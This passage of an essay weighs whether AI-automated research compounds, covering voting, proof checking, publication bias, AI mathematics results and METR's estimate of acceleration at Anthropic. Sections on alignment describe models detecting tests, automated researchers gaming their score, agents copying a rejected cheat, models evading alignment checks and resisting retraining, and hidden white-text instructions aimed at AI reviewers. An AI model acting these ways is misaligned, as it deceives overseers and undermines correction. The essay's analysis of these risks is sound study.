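If each copy is wrong 5 percent of the time and the vote counter fails 1 percent of the time, the result of the vote is wrong 1.7 percent of the time. Repeated voting brings the error rate down to slightly above the counter's failure rate and keeps it there. But if the counter fails more than one time in six, repeated voting raises the error rate until the output is wrong half the time.

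Tripling the machine at every step soon becomes impractical. Von Neumann estimated that a calculation 160 steps deep would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe. A better design carries each signal on a bundle of wires. After each operation, it shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and replaces each group with its majority value. If 10 percent of the wires are wrong and the parts work perfectly, one round leaves 2.8 percent wrong, and a second leaves 0.2 percent.

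The bundles have to be large, but reliability improves very quickly with size. If the parts fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails in about 3 percent of operations, while a bundle of 10,000 fails in a few of every ten billion. If the parts fail more than about 1.1 percent of the time, no bundle is large enough to be reliable.

The shuffling keeps the errors in each group independent. Von Neumann warned that without it, a machine whose output feeds back into its input may keep repeating its errors. A shared library of research results has the same kind of feedback. Copies of one AI model also share some mistakes, and voting can't remove those. If every copy gets the same 1 percent of steps wrong, the error rate will be at least 1 percent no matter how many copies vote.

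### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to language models solving the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks.

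Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Several agents answered each time, and the system accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

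If an agent is right 99 percent of the time, a three-vote lead lets through about one error in a million moves, and a four-vote lead about one in 96 million, so the lead needed grows very slowly as the task gets longer. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, was wrong about once in a thousand moves. A lead of three was therefore enough, and the system finished the puzzle without an error.

Voting at every step helped the agents greatly. Suppose three agents each work through the chain of 50 results separately and compare only their final conclusions. The chance that at least two of the three chains are free of errors is under 2 percent. If the agents instead vote on each result before moving on, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 results are correct is about 70 percent.

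Errors weren't fully independent even in this simple puzzle. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the agent's reasoning had gone wrong.

The experiment is good evidence that voting can make execution reliable, but it provides little evidence about discovery. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and every move had one correct answer that agents could state in exactly the same form. In research, two agents may give different answers that are both reasonable, and the most common answer to a hard question may be wrong.

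### What different checks cost and miss

Most research therefore needs checks that compare a result with something other than another agent's opinion. The table ranks five kinds of check, roughly from most to least reliable at catching the errors they are designed for.

| Check | Cost of each use | How a wrong result can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Low, once someone has written a formal proof | The formal statement differs from the claim people care about |
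| Replication | High, because someone repeats the experiment | Both experiments have the same flaw in their design |
| Measurement on held-out data (data the researcher hasn't used) | Low to moderate | Researchers measure so often that they fit the held-out data too |
| Software tests | Very low | The error is in something the tests don't cover |
| Expert review | High, in specialists' time | The argument is convincing and the reviewer doesn't see the underlying work |

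The ranking is approximate, since a good set of tests can be more useful than a careless replication. Of the five kinds of check, only expert review can judge whether the researcher proved, measured or tested the right thing. It makes sense to run the checks that take the least work first and save replication and expert review for results that pass.

Every check except the proof checker gets weaker when agents can keep trying. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of wrong results, but an agent can submit up to ten versions of the same wrong result. If each version has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, one will get through about 65 percent of the time. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness because it rejects every invalid proof, however many an agent submits.

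### When failures go unrecorded

Even a replicated claim can be false if researchers hear only about the replications that worked. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this happens. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones, and readers update their beliefs without knowing what is missing. Testing stops when readers are nearly certain that the claim is true or that it is false.

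For example, suppose an experiment wrongly supports a false claim 5 percent of the time and misses a true one 40 percent of the time. A reader who knows these rates should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 12 after a positive result and divide them by about 2.4 after a negative one. If the claim is false, a hundred experiments would typically produce five positive results and 95 negative ones, which together should leave almost no doubt that it is false. But if journals publish the five positive results and only ten of the negative ones, the odds rise about 44-fold, and a reader who started at even odds would become 98 percent sure that the false claim is true.

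Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates, a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20 percent as likely to be published as positive ones. The real ratio can be lower. Among antidepressant studies registered with the US drug regulator, 37 of the 38 positive ones were published as positive. Only three of the 24 negative ones were published as negative, and five more were published as positive.

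Demanding more evidence doesn't always prevent false claims from being accepted. When too few negative results are published, each new publication makes a false claim look more likely on average, so a stricter standard only delays its acceptance. When experiments are less accurate, a stricter standard can even make acceptance more likely, because a few early negative results are less likely to get the claim rejected.

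Large numbers of automated researchers could make this worse. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a finding is less likely to be true when more teams seek statistically significant results on the same subject. If 1,000 agents each test a worthless idea with a 5 percent false positive rate, about 50 will wrongly find that it works. A system that stores only improvements would keep those 50 results and lose the other 950.

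A company can fix this much more easily than a scientific field can, because its agents have no careers to protect and its computers can log every run. It would still have to decide what agents see. Agents given a long history of attempts tend to make smaller and smaller changes, and in Vaid's experiments later agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. The company could sensibly store the failures and look them up whenever other work is about to rely on a result.

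Checking at that point is also efficient, because a wrong result does most of its harm once a field accepts it. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* cites the claim that stress causes ulcers as an example. Nissen and colleagues found that fields accepted false claims less often when negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance. If only 20 of 1,000 results become widely used, a company could replicate all 20.

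### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics has the best check and the clearest examples of AI results that build on earlier AI results. On October 6, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written papers. One gave a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. The new method reduces that count by a factor of only a tiny power of log *N*, making it faster "in some VERY theoretical sense" (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*).

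Seven weeks later, on November 24, OpenAI published the full answer for the standard theoretical model, which counts only additions and multiplications by constants. According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the transform needs about *N*√(log *N*) operations, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. The paper credits OpenAI's earlier preprints and improvements people had posted online.

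It isn't clear how much the November method builds on the October one. As Maier describes it, the new algorithm starts from a simpler transform that uses only plus and minus signs, and predicts most of the output with a polynomial. The October result may mainly have shown that the old method could be beaten. The other half of the answer, that no algorithm can do better, certainly depends on other AI work, because it uses a theory from a companion OpenAI paper. That theory is also the basis for a result on multiplying matrices (grids of numbers).

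Two AI results on matrix multiplication fit together exactly. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and many experts expected the best possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's October release showed that 9/4 is achievable, and its November paper proved that nothing lower is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was surprised by the answer, and even more surprised that an AI could prove any such limit above 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the result overturns the conjecture that matrices can be multiplied almost as fast as someone can write down their entries.

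The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed a different pattern. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a long list of simple conditions. The hypothesis stated that the time any algorithm needs to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a faster algorithm, which an internal Claude model found on October 16 after writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's AI found a similar result at about the same time. Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent, with neither system building on the other's result.

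People then built on the AI systems' findings. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result also gives a faster way to simulate a broad class of theoretical machines. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas were their own, but ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring definitions and proof approaches.

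Simpler proofs are an underrated way for results to compound, because they make the next step easier. The refutation also shows why it helps to record what each result depends on. For years, researchers had proved that various problems were hard if the hypothesis was true. Because they had stated this assumption, everyone could see at once which conclusions were no longer supported. Those conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they now need another argument.

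AI results in mathematics do accumulate, and later ones build on earlier ones within weeks. There is much less evidence that the October results made the November ones arrive sooner. OpenAI may have had a better model by then or used more computing power, and nobody has tested whether the later results would have come as quickly without the earlier papers. These theorems also do little to improve the AI systems that found them. For a million samples, the new Fourier method could cut the work by at most a factor of four or five, and Maier expects practical overhead, which the theoretical model ignores, to cancel even that saving.

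### What the checked proofs guaranteed

OpenAI's Fourier and matrix results and both refutations of the hypothesis came with formal proofs in the proof checker Lean. A complete Lean proof guarantees that the theorem follows from the stated definitions and the basic axioms of mathematics. Later researchers can use the theorem without reading the proof, and it can't introduce an error into their work as long as they use exactly what it states.

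Outsiders can confirm this with little effort. Maier describes a blogger who rebuilt the Fourier proof on an Apple computer in about four hours. The blogger found no unfinished steps or extra assumptions, and the checker rejected the theorem when they deliberately changed its exponent from 1/2 to 1/3. For the matrix result, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports a similar rebuild that passed two different checking programs.

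Computer checking guarantees only what the formal statement contains. OpenAI's Lean proof for 3-SAT gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, and the Fourier formalization leaves out the paper's corollary on multiplying polynomials. Go Check Yourself found that the matrix paper's formal proof didn't extend to general Boolean circuits, the usual model of computer hardware, and added a proof to connect them. A later result that relied on a paper's wording instead of the formal theorem could depend on claims the computer hadn't checked.

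Someone also has to check that the definitions mean what they appear to mean. Another paper in the October release, on multiplying whole numbers, had no Lean proof when the mathematician David Harvey (2026) discussed it in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. Harvey wrote that a Lean proof would greatly increase confidence in the result, provided that a Lean expert had checked the initial definitions and the statement of the theorem.

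A proof checker doesn't test whether anyone understands a theorem or should care about it. The page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". Harvey, one of the few people who know the earlier multiplication algorithm in detail, understood only a small fraction of the new paper after two weeks of hard work.

A checked proof also doesn't establish who deserves credit. The new multiplication algorithm builds directly on one that Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021, but readers can learn this only from the paper or from Harvey, because Lean records which theorems a proof uses, not where the ideas came from. Similarly, the evidence that Claude found its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input is Anthropic's own statement. This makes compounding harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing which results led to which.

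### Where checks are weak

Research on AI alignment has nothing comparable to Lean. Lermen argues that the properties researchers want AI systems to have are hard to define and score. They include honesty, not seeking power, and corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction. Alignment also raises conceptual questions that experiments alone can't answer, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions in an emergency.

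Another difficulty is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Lermen cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one transcript from a test and one from real use, correctly identified which was which about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model's output stated that it was in a test in about 1 percent of transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity found signs that it had detected the test in 29 percent. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. A method that seemed to make this model safer might therefore only have made it better at detecting tests.

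This doesn't apply equally to all alignment research. Some work on interpreting models' internals has benchmarks, and Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had a numerical score to improve, although they found ways to game it. But a good score on such a task is only indirect evidence that a method will work on a more capable model.

In most fields, a mistaken result eventually causes trouble for people who rely on it. But an alignment method might appear to work on every model until one is capable enough to evade it, and Lermen argues that people may then be unable to retrain or replace that model. Researchers could therefore build on a convincing but wrong result for years before anyone found the error.

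When checks are weak, researchers also can't know how weak they are. If a check caught only 30 percent of errors, the chance that all 50 results in the chain were sound would be 17 percent instead of 78, but researchers couldn't tell these cases apart without knowing how many errors had passed unnoticed. If Lermen is right that automation therefore helps AI capabilities research more than alignment research, results could compound in capabilities research while alignment research only accumulated plausible papers.

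### AI systems as reviewers

Harvey's experience is the best argument that AI reviewers can close the gap. After giving up on reading the multiplication paper, Harvey asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain it. The model seemed to understand the whole paper within minutes, answered detailed technical questions about it and judged the proof correct. Harvey questioned it for two weeks and came to think the result was plausible. If AI systems can do this for alignment papers, every result could have a patient, well-informed reviewer. Some evidence from outside mathematics is also encouraging. For example, an AI reviewer kept rejecting two weak machine-learning papers through fifteen rounds of revision.

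Harvey also expected that thousands of copies of leading models had examined the proof by then, and that if they had found a mistake, "surely we would have heard by now". The lack of reported mistakes is much weaker evidence if the copies all tend to miss the same ones. In mathematics, a Lean proof can settle whether the result is correct, but alignment research may have no equivalent check.

Lermen doubts that anyone can build a reliable automated overseer, because that is one of the problems alignment researchers are trying to solve. A reviewer that shares the author's faults might approve results that hide those faults.

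A reviewer can be useful without being perfectly aligned, as long as it catches enough errors that the author and the other checks miss. A company can measure this by planting known errors in papers and counting how many the reviewer finds. This test would give a fairly good estimate for coding bugs and bad statistics, but a much less trustworthy one for alignment, because people can plant only the kinds of deception they have already thought of.

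## Selecting and absorbing a large volume of results

A correct result adds nothing to later research until someone finds it, judges that it matters and uses it. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists made almost no use of them until 1900. Thousands of automated researchers could easily produce results faster than anyone can find, judge and use them.

Suppose agents produce 10,000 sound results a month, 1 percent of them important, and a company's staff have time to study 1,000. If the staff choose at random, they will find about 10 of the 100 important ones. A filter that passes 90 percent of the important results and 10 percent of the rest leaves 1,080 to read, and the staff will find about 83. Now suppose output rises tenfold. The filter passes 10,800 results, but the staff still read 1,000 and find about 83. Once the filter passes more results than the staff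 can read, extra output helps only if the filter gets more selective.

### What happens when a field publishes too much

Human science may already have trouble selecting and absorbing a large volume of results. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analyses about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, across 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them, to find out what happens when researchers publish more papers on a subject in a year.

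Large fields may favour old work for two reasons. Overloaded readers judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors stay close to those. New ideas also need time to spread, and when too many arrive at once, they hinder each other's spread.

Citation patterns fit this. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations and the least-cited half received 43.7 percent. At 100,000 papers a year, those shares were 16.7 percent and about 20 percent. The table gives Chu and Evans's estimates for fields in general. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on.

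| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1 percent | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers that are highly disruptive | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans interpret the short time in the second row as a worrying sign that new papers in large fields no longer build an audience gradually, but become famous almost at once or not at all.

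The last row is less discouraging when converted from shares to numbers. It implies 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the small field and 600 in the large one. A hundred times the output therefore brings about seven times as many, an elasticity of roughly 0.4, so returns diminish steeply but the number of highly disruptive papers still grows.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. The same paper, on a method for measuring protein, has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans acknowledge that nobody would call the field stagnant. The disruption measure also tends to make papers with longer reference lists look less disruptive, because later papers are more likely to cite at least one of the same references.

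The cause is also uncertain. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* describes a rival explanation, in which a young field tries many directions, settles on a fruitful one and then grows because of it. Field size still had a significant effect after they accounted for the passage of time, and even veteran researchers cited the famous papers more in years when their field published more. This evidence makes overload plausible but does not prove it.

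Automated researchers wouldn't have to tie every idea to a famous paper to get it published. But any agent that can consider only a few earlier results has to choose which ones, and the easy way is to choose the most popular.

### The burden of knowledge

Even with a perfect filter, the amount of important work researchers must learn would keep growing. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) that this makes innovation harder over time. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. As knowledge grows, they must either study for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or specialise, which leaves them dependent on colleagues.

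For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the microprocessor's architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip. Perhaps only one person, Federico Faggin, knew how.

US patents show both responses. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. In fields where each patent built on a larger body of earlier patents, teams were bigger and inventors more specialised.

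The age at first invention, however, was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones argues that people avoid fields that demand more study for the same reward, so they each learn a narrower part of a field when there is more to learn. The age data are the weakest, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for.

Much of this burden doesn't apply to AI, since every copy of a model starts work with the same training. That training also provides some knowledge of nearly every field, so one agent could in principle do the work of both Hoff and Faggin.

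Agents still need computing to keep up with results that appeared after the model's training. Suppose each agent writes one paper a month and reads everyone else's, and that writing a paper takes 1,000 times as much computing as reading one. Reading then takes up 9 percent of the computing with 100 agents, half with 1,000, and 91 percent with 10,000. Long before that point, agents would need summaries or a way to choose what to read.

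The company could instead train its next model on the new results, so that every copy could use them from the start. But this takes months, and training on everything doesn't necessarily enable a model to identify which results matter.

In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as running out of easy ideas does, so estimates of the depletion parameter, β, from human research probably include some of its effect. If AI avoids most of this burden, β should be lower for automated researchers, which makes acceleration more likely than the historical estimates imply. The patent data don't show how much lower β would be.

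### The growth of AI-written papers

Papers have become easier to write, which has already put human readers under strain. arXiv is the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

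AI isn't responsible for all of this growth, but its use is widespread. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from changes in word frequency that language models had modified the text of up to 22 percent of computer science papers by September 2024. By August 2026, the practice had become normal in at least one large field, according to the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

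*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of how AI writing affects the quality of research. It uses 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 to compare authors before and after their first paper with signs of AI writing. Their output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on a biology server and 60 percent on a social science server, relative to similar authors who hadn't adopted AI. These figures may be too high, because authors may adopt AI when they are already becoming more productive.

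AI writing also made the complexity of a paper's prose, which readers had relied on as a clue, stop working as one. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference by the end of the study, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Readers therefore lost a quick way to sort papers just as the number of papers grew. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may start relying on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would favour established names much as Chu and Evans's overloaded readers do.

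arXiv has responded with tighter and tighter rules, which Gault (2026) lists:

- In late 2025, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. (According to Avasthi (2026), authors can still post them after peer review.)
- In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.
- In May, it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output.
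- In October, it limited everyone to two submissions a month.

arXiv's bans can catch only careless authors. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of the evidence arXiv looks for, such as references to nonexistent papers or a leftover note from the model about filling in the real numbers. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts support the policy but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale.

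The October limit is aimed at the small group of authors who, according to arXiv, take up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time and delay good papers by days or weeks. It didn't reduce total submissions at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, though one month is too short for a fair test. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

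As Avasthi points out, the current rule makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much volunteers can read. Avasthi argues that it should depend on how much science people are doing. But if nobody can sort the extra papers, posting them wouldn't make the good ones easier to find.

### Servers with AI reviewers

Another response is to have AI do the sorting. The Agents4Science conference in 2025 had AI authors and AI reviewers, with people judging only the top-ranked papers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *aiXiv*, propose a permanent server where agents submit papers or research proposals, AI reviewers look up related work and suggest improvements, and the agents revise and resubmit. The server publishes a submission if at least three of five AI reviewers vote for it. It also scans submissions for hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request for a positive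 review written in white text.

Having several AI reviewers vote on a paper helps only if they make different mistakes, as with other votes among AI systems. If each of five reviewers wrongly accepted a weak paper 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority would do so only about 6 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues report that papers improve significantly after review and revision, but aiXiv also uses AI reviewers to compare the old and new versions, so some of the improvement may only reflect what those reviewers prefer. To test whether the reviewers can recognise good work, Zhang and colleagues used papers that a major conference had accepted or rejected, but left out those with average scores between 5 and 6. These borderline papers are the hardest to judge, and automated researchers of ordinary ability would probably produce many of them.

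Getting papers accepted is also the wrong goal for a company that wants its research to compound. aiXiv's standard is roughly that of a workshop, and a server that accepts every competent paper still leaves readers with too many.

### More code and ideas than people can review

Anthropic has run into the same problem internally. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity is the relevant measure for absorption, since someone has to review all those lines whether or not they are useful.

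Human review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts when only one part of a process speeds up. Anthropic's staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue.

Security research is an even clearer example. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the main difficulty in cyber defence is now fixing flaws quickly enough, rather than finding them. Even a correct and important finding protects nobody until someone writes and installs a patch.

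To handle the volume of its own code, Anthropic uses an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so catching even a third is useful. But the company doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and people would have to spend time on those. And if serious bugs had increased eightfold along with the code, catching a third of them would still leave more than five times as many as before.

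### How well AI can read for everyone else

AI could absorb results as well as produce them. If a thousand agents can write papers, another thousand could filter, summarise and combine them. This argument is more convincing for some of these jobs than for others.

AI is already good at finding earlier work. Kusumegi and colleagues studied what people read on arXiv after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing began opening books 26 percent more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Authors who adopted AI also cited slightly newer work, and no more of the famous papers than before. These effects are small and come from early models, but they are evidence against the fear that AI readers would further entrench the most-cited papers.

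AI has also become good at rerunning other people's work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems scored about 20 percent in 2024 and nearly the maximum 15 months later. An agent could therefore discard results that don't reproduce before anyone spends time on them, but this check wouldn't remove trivial results that do reproduce.

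Judging which results are important is harder. Kanke's test of research taste did not show that the experiments agents ranked highest were better than the ones they wrote down first, and a filter that performed like that would not save its readers any time.

Some results can be put to use without anyone reading them. When Karpathy's agent found a change that made training faster, it kept the change in the shared code, and every later experiment used it. The test that showed the change worked also determined whether to adopt it. Similarly, at Anthropic in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A falling error rate could show that the fixes were working, without anyone ranking them by importance.

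Making AI cheaper to run is mostly work of this kind, so the feedback loop in the growth equation could keep going even if nobody read most of the results. But a new approach to building AI may do worse than the existing method until people or agents have spent months improving it, so someone has to choose it from thousands of other unproven ideas before any test can show it was worth the effort.

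## What has been measured at AI companies

If research is compounding at an AI company, its models should be improving faster than they used to. Figures from three companies in autumn 2026 differ on whether this is happening. Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, Google DeepMind found no significant change in its pace, and OpenAI's record shows a sudden acceleration in one stage of training.

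### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees. The team studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

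METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

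The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

Much of the evidence for acceleration depends on a few unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with an otherwise steady pace. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace matches the data quite well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

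Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is credible, but its conclusion is an expert judgement that outsiders can't reproduce.

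Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

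The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

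### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR had no decisive evidence for the figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

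METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't account for the change, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But companies also use compute to test ideas before they train their main models. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more of this experimental compute, because otherwise the researchers' ideas would go untested.

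Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

Progress triples if labour and experimental compute both triple, but rises by a factor of only 1.8 if labour alone does. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent once the extra compute is counted separately. The argument is sound, but the share depends on how much Anthropic's experimental compute grew, which the company hasn't published.

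Another objection is that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI benefited from earlier, rather than from AI assistance. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024), notes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People attribute the first change to reinforcement learning and the second to AI assistance, but each company sped up only once, and by about the same factor.

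This is a good explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration. It could also explain why the faster pace has lasted, since OpenAI's lasted too. A new training method can speed up some kinds of progress and not others. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration on four measures and did not find it on one, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that sort of task.

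Even if METR's 80 percent figure is right, the AI systems were mostly helping people do research. EconoTimes reports that METR found they had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently. Favaro and Clark describe the same situation, in which people choose the direction and AI does much of the work. The figure is therefore limited evidence of what automated researchers could do without people.

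### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. The calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. When algorithms account for half of normal progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, and when they account for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause.
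2. Better algorithms depend on experimental compute as well as labour. If the two count equally and only labour speeds up, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. After several months, maintaining the new pace takes still more labour, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

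A tenfold speedup in this sense is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work, including thinking, reading and meetings, every day. It would achieve much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people on the larger staff would duplicate some of one another's work and have to wait for one another.

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar definition and described even a fourfold speedup at Anthropic as very unlikely. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated a speedup of more than twofold, based on Anthropic's staff merging eight times as much code. This estimate assumes each line is as useful as before, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. By October, some staff estimates in informal polls at Anthropic were as high as twelvefold. Cotra finds the polls surprisingly close to the calculated figure, but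 METR gave them little weight because people had answered without much thought.

The second step matters most. The table shows how much faster labour would have to be, without accounting for improvements getting harder to find.

| Weight of labour in research | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Algorithms improve 3 times as fast |
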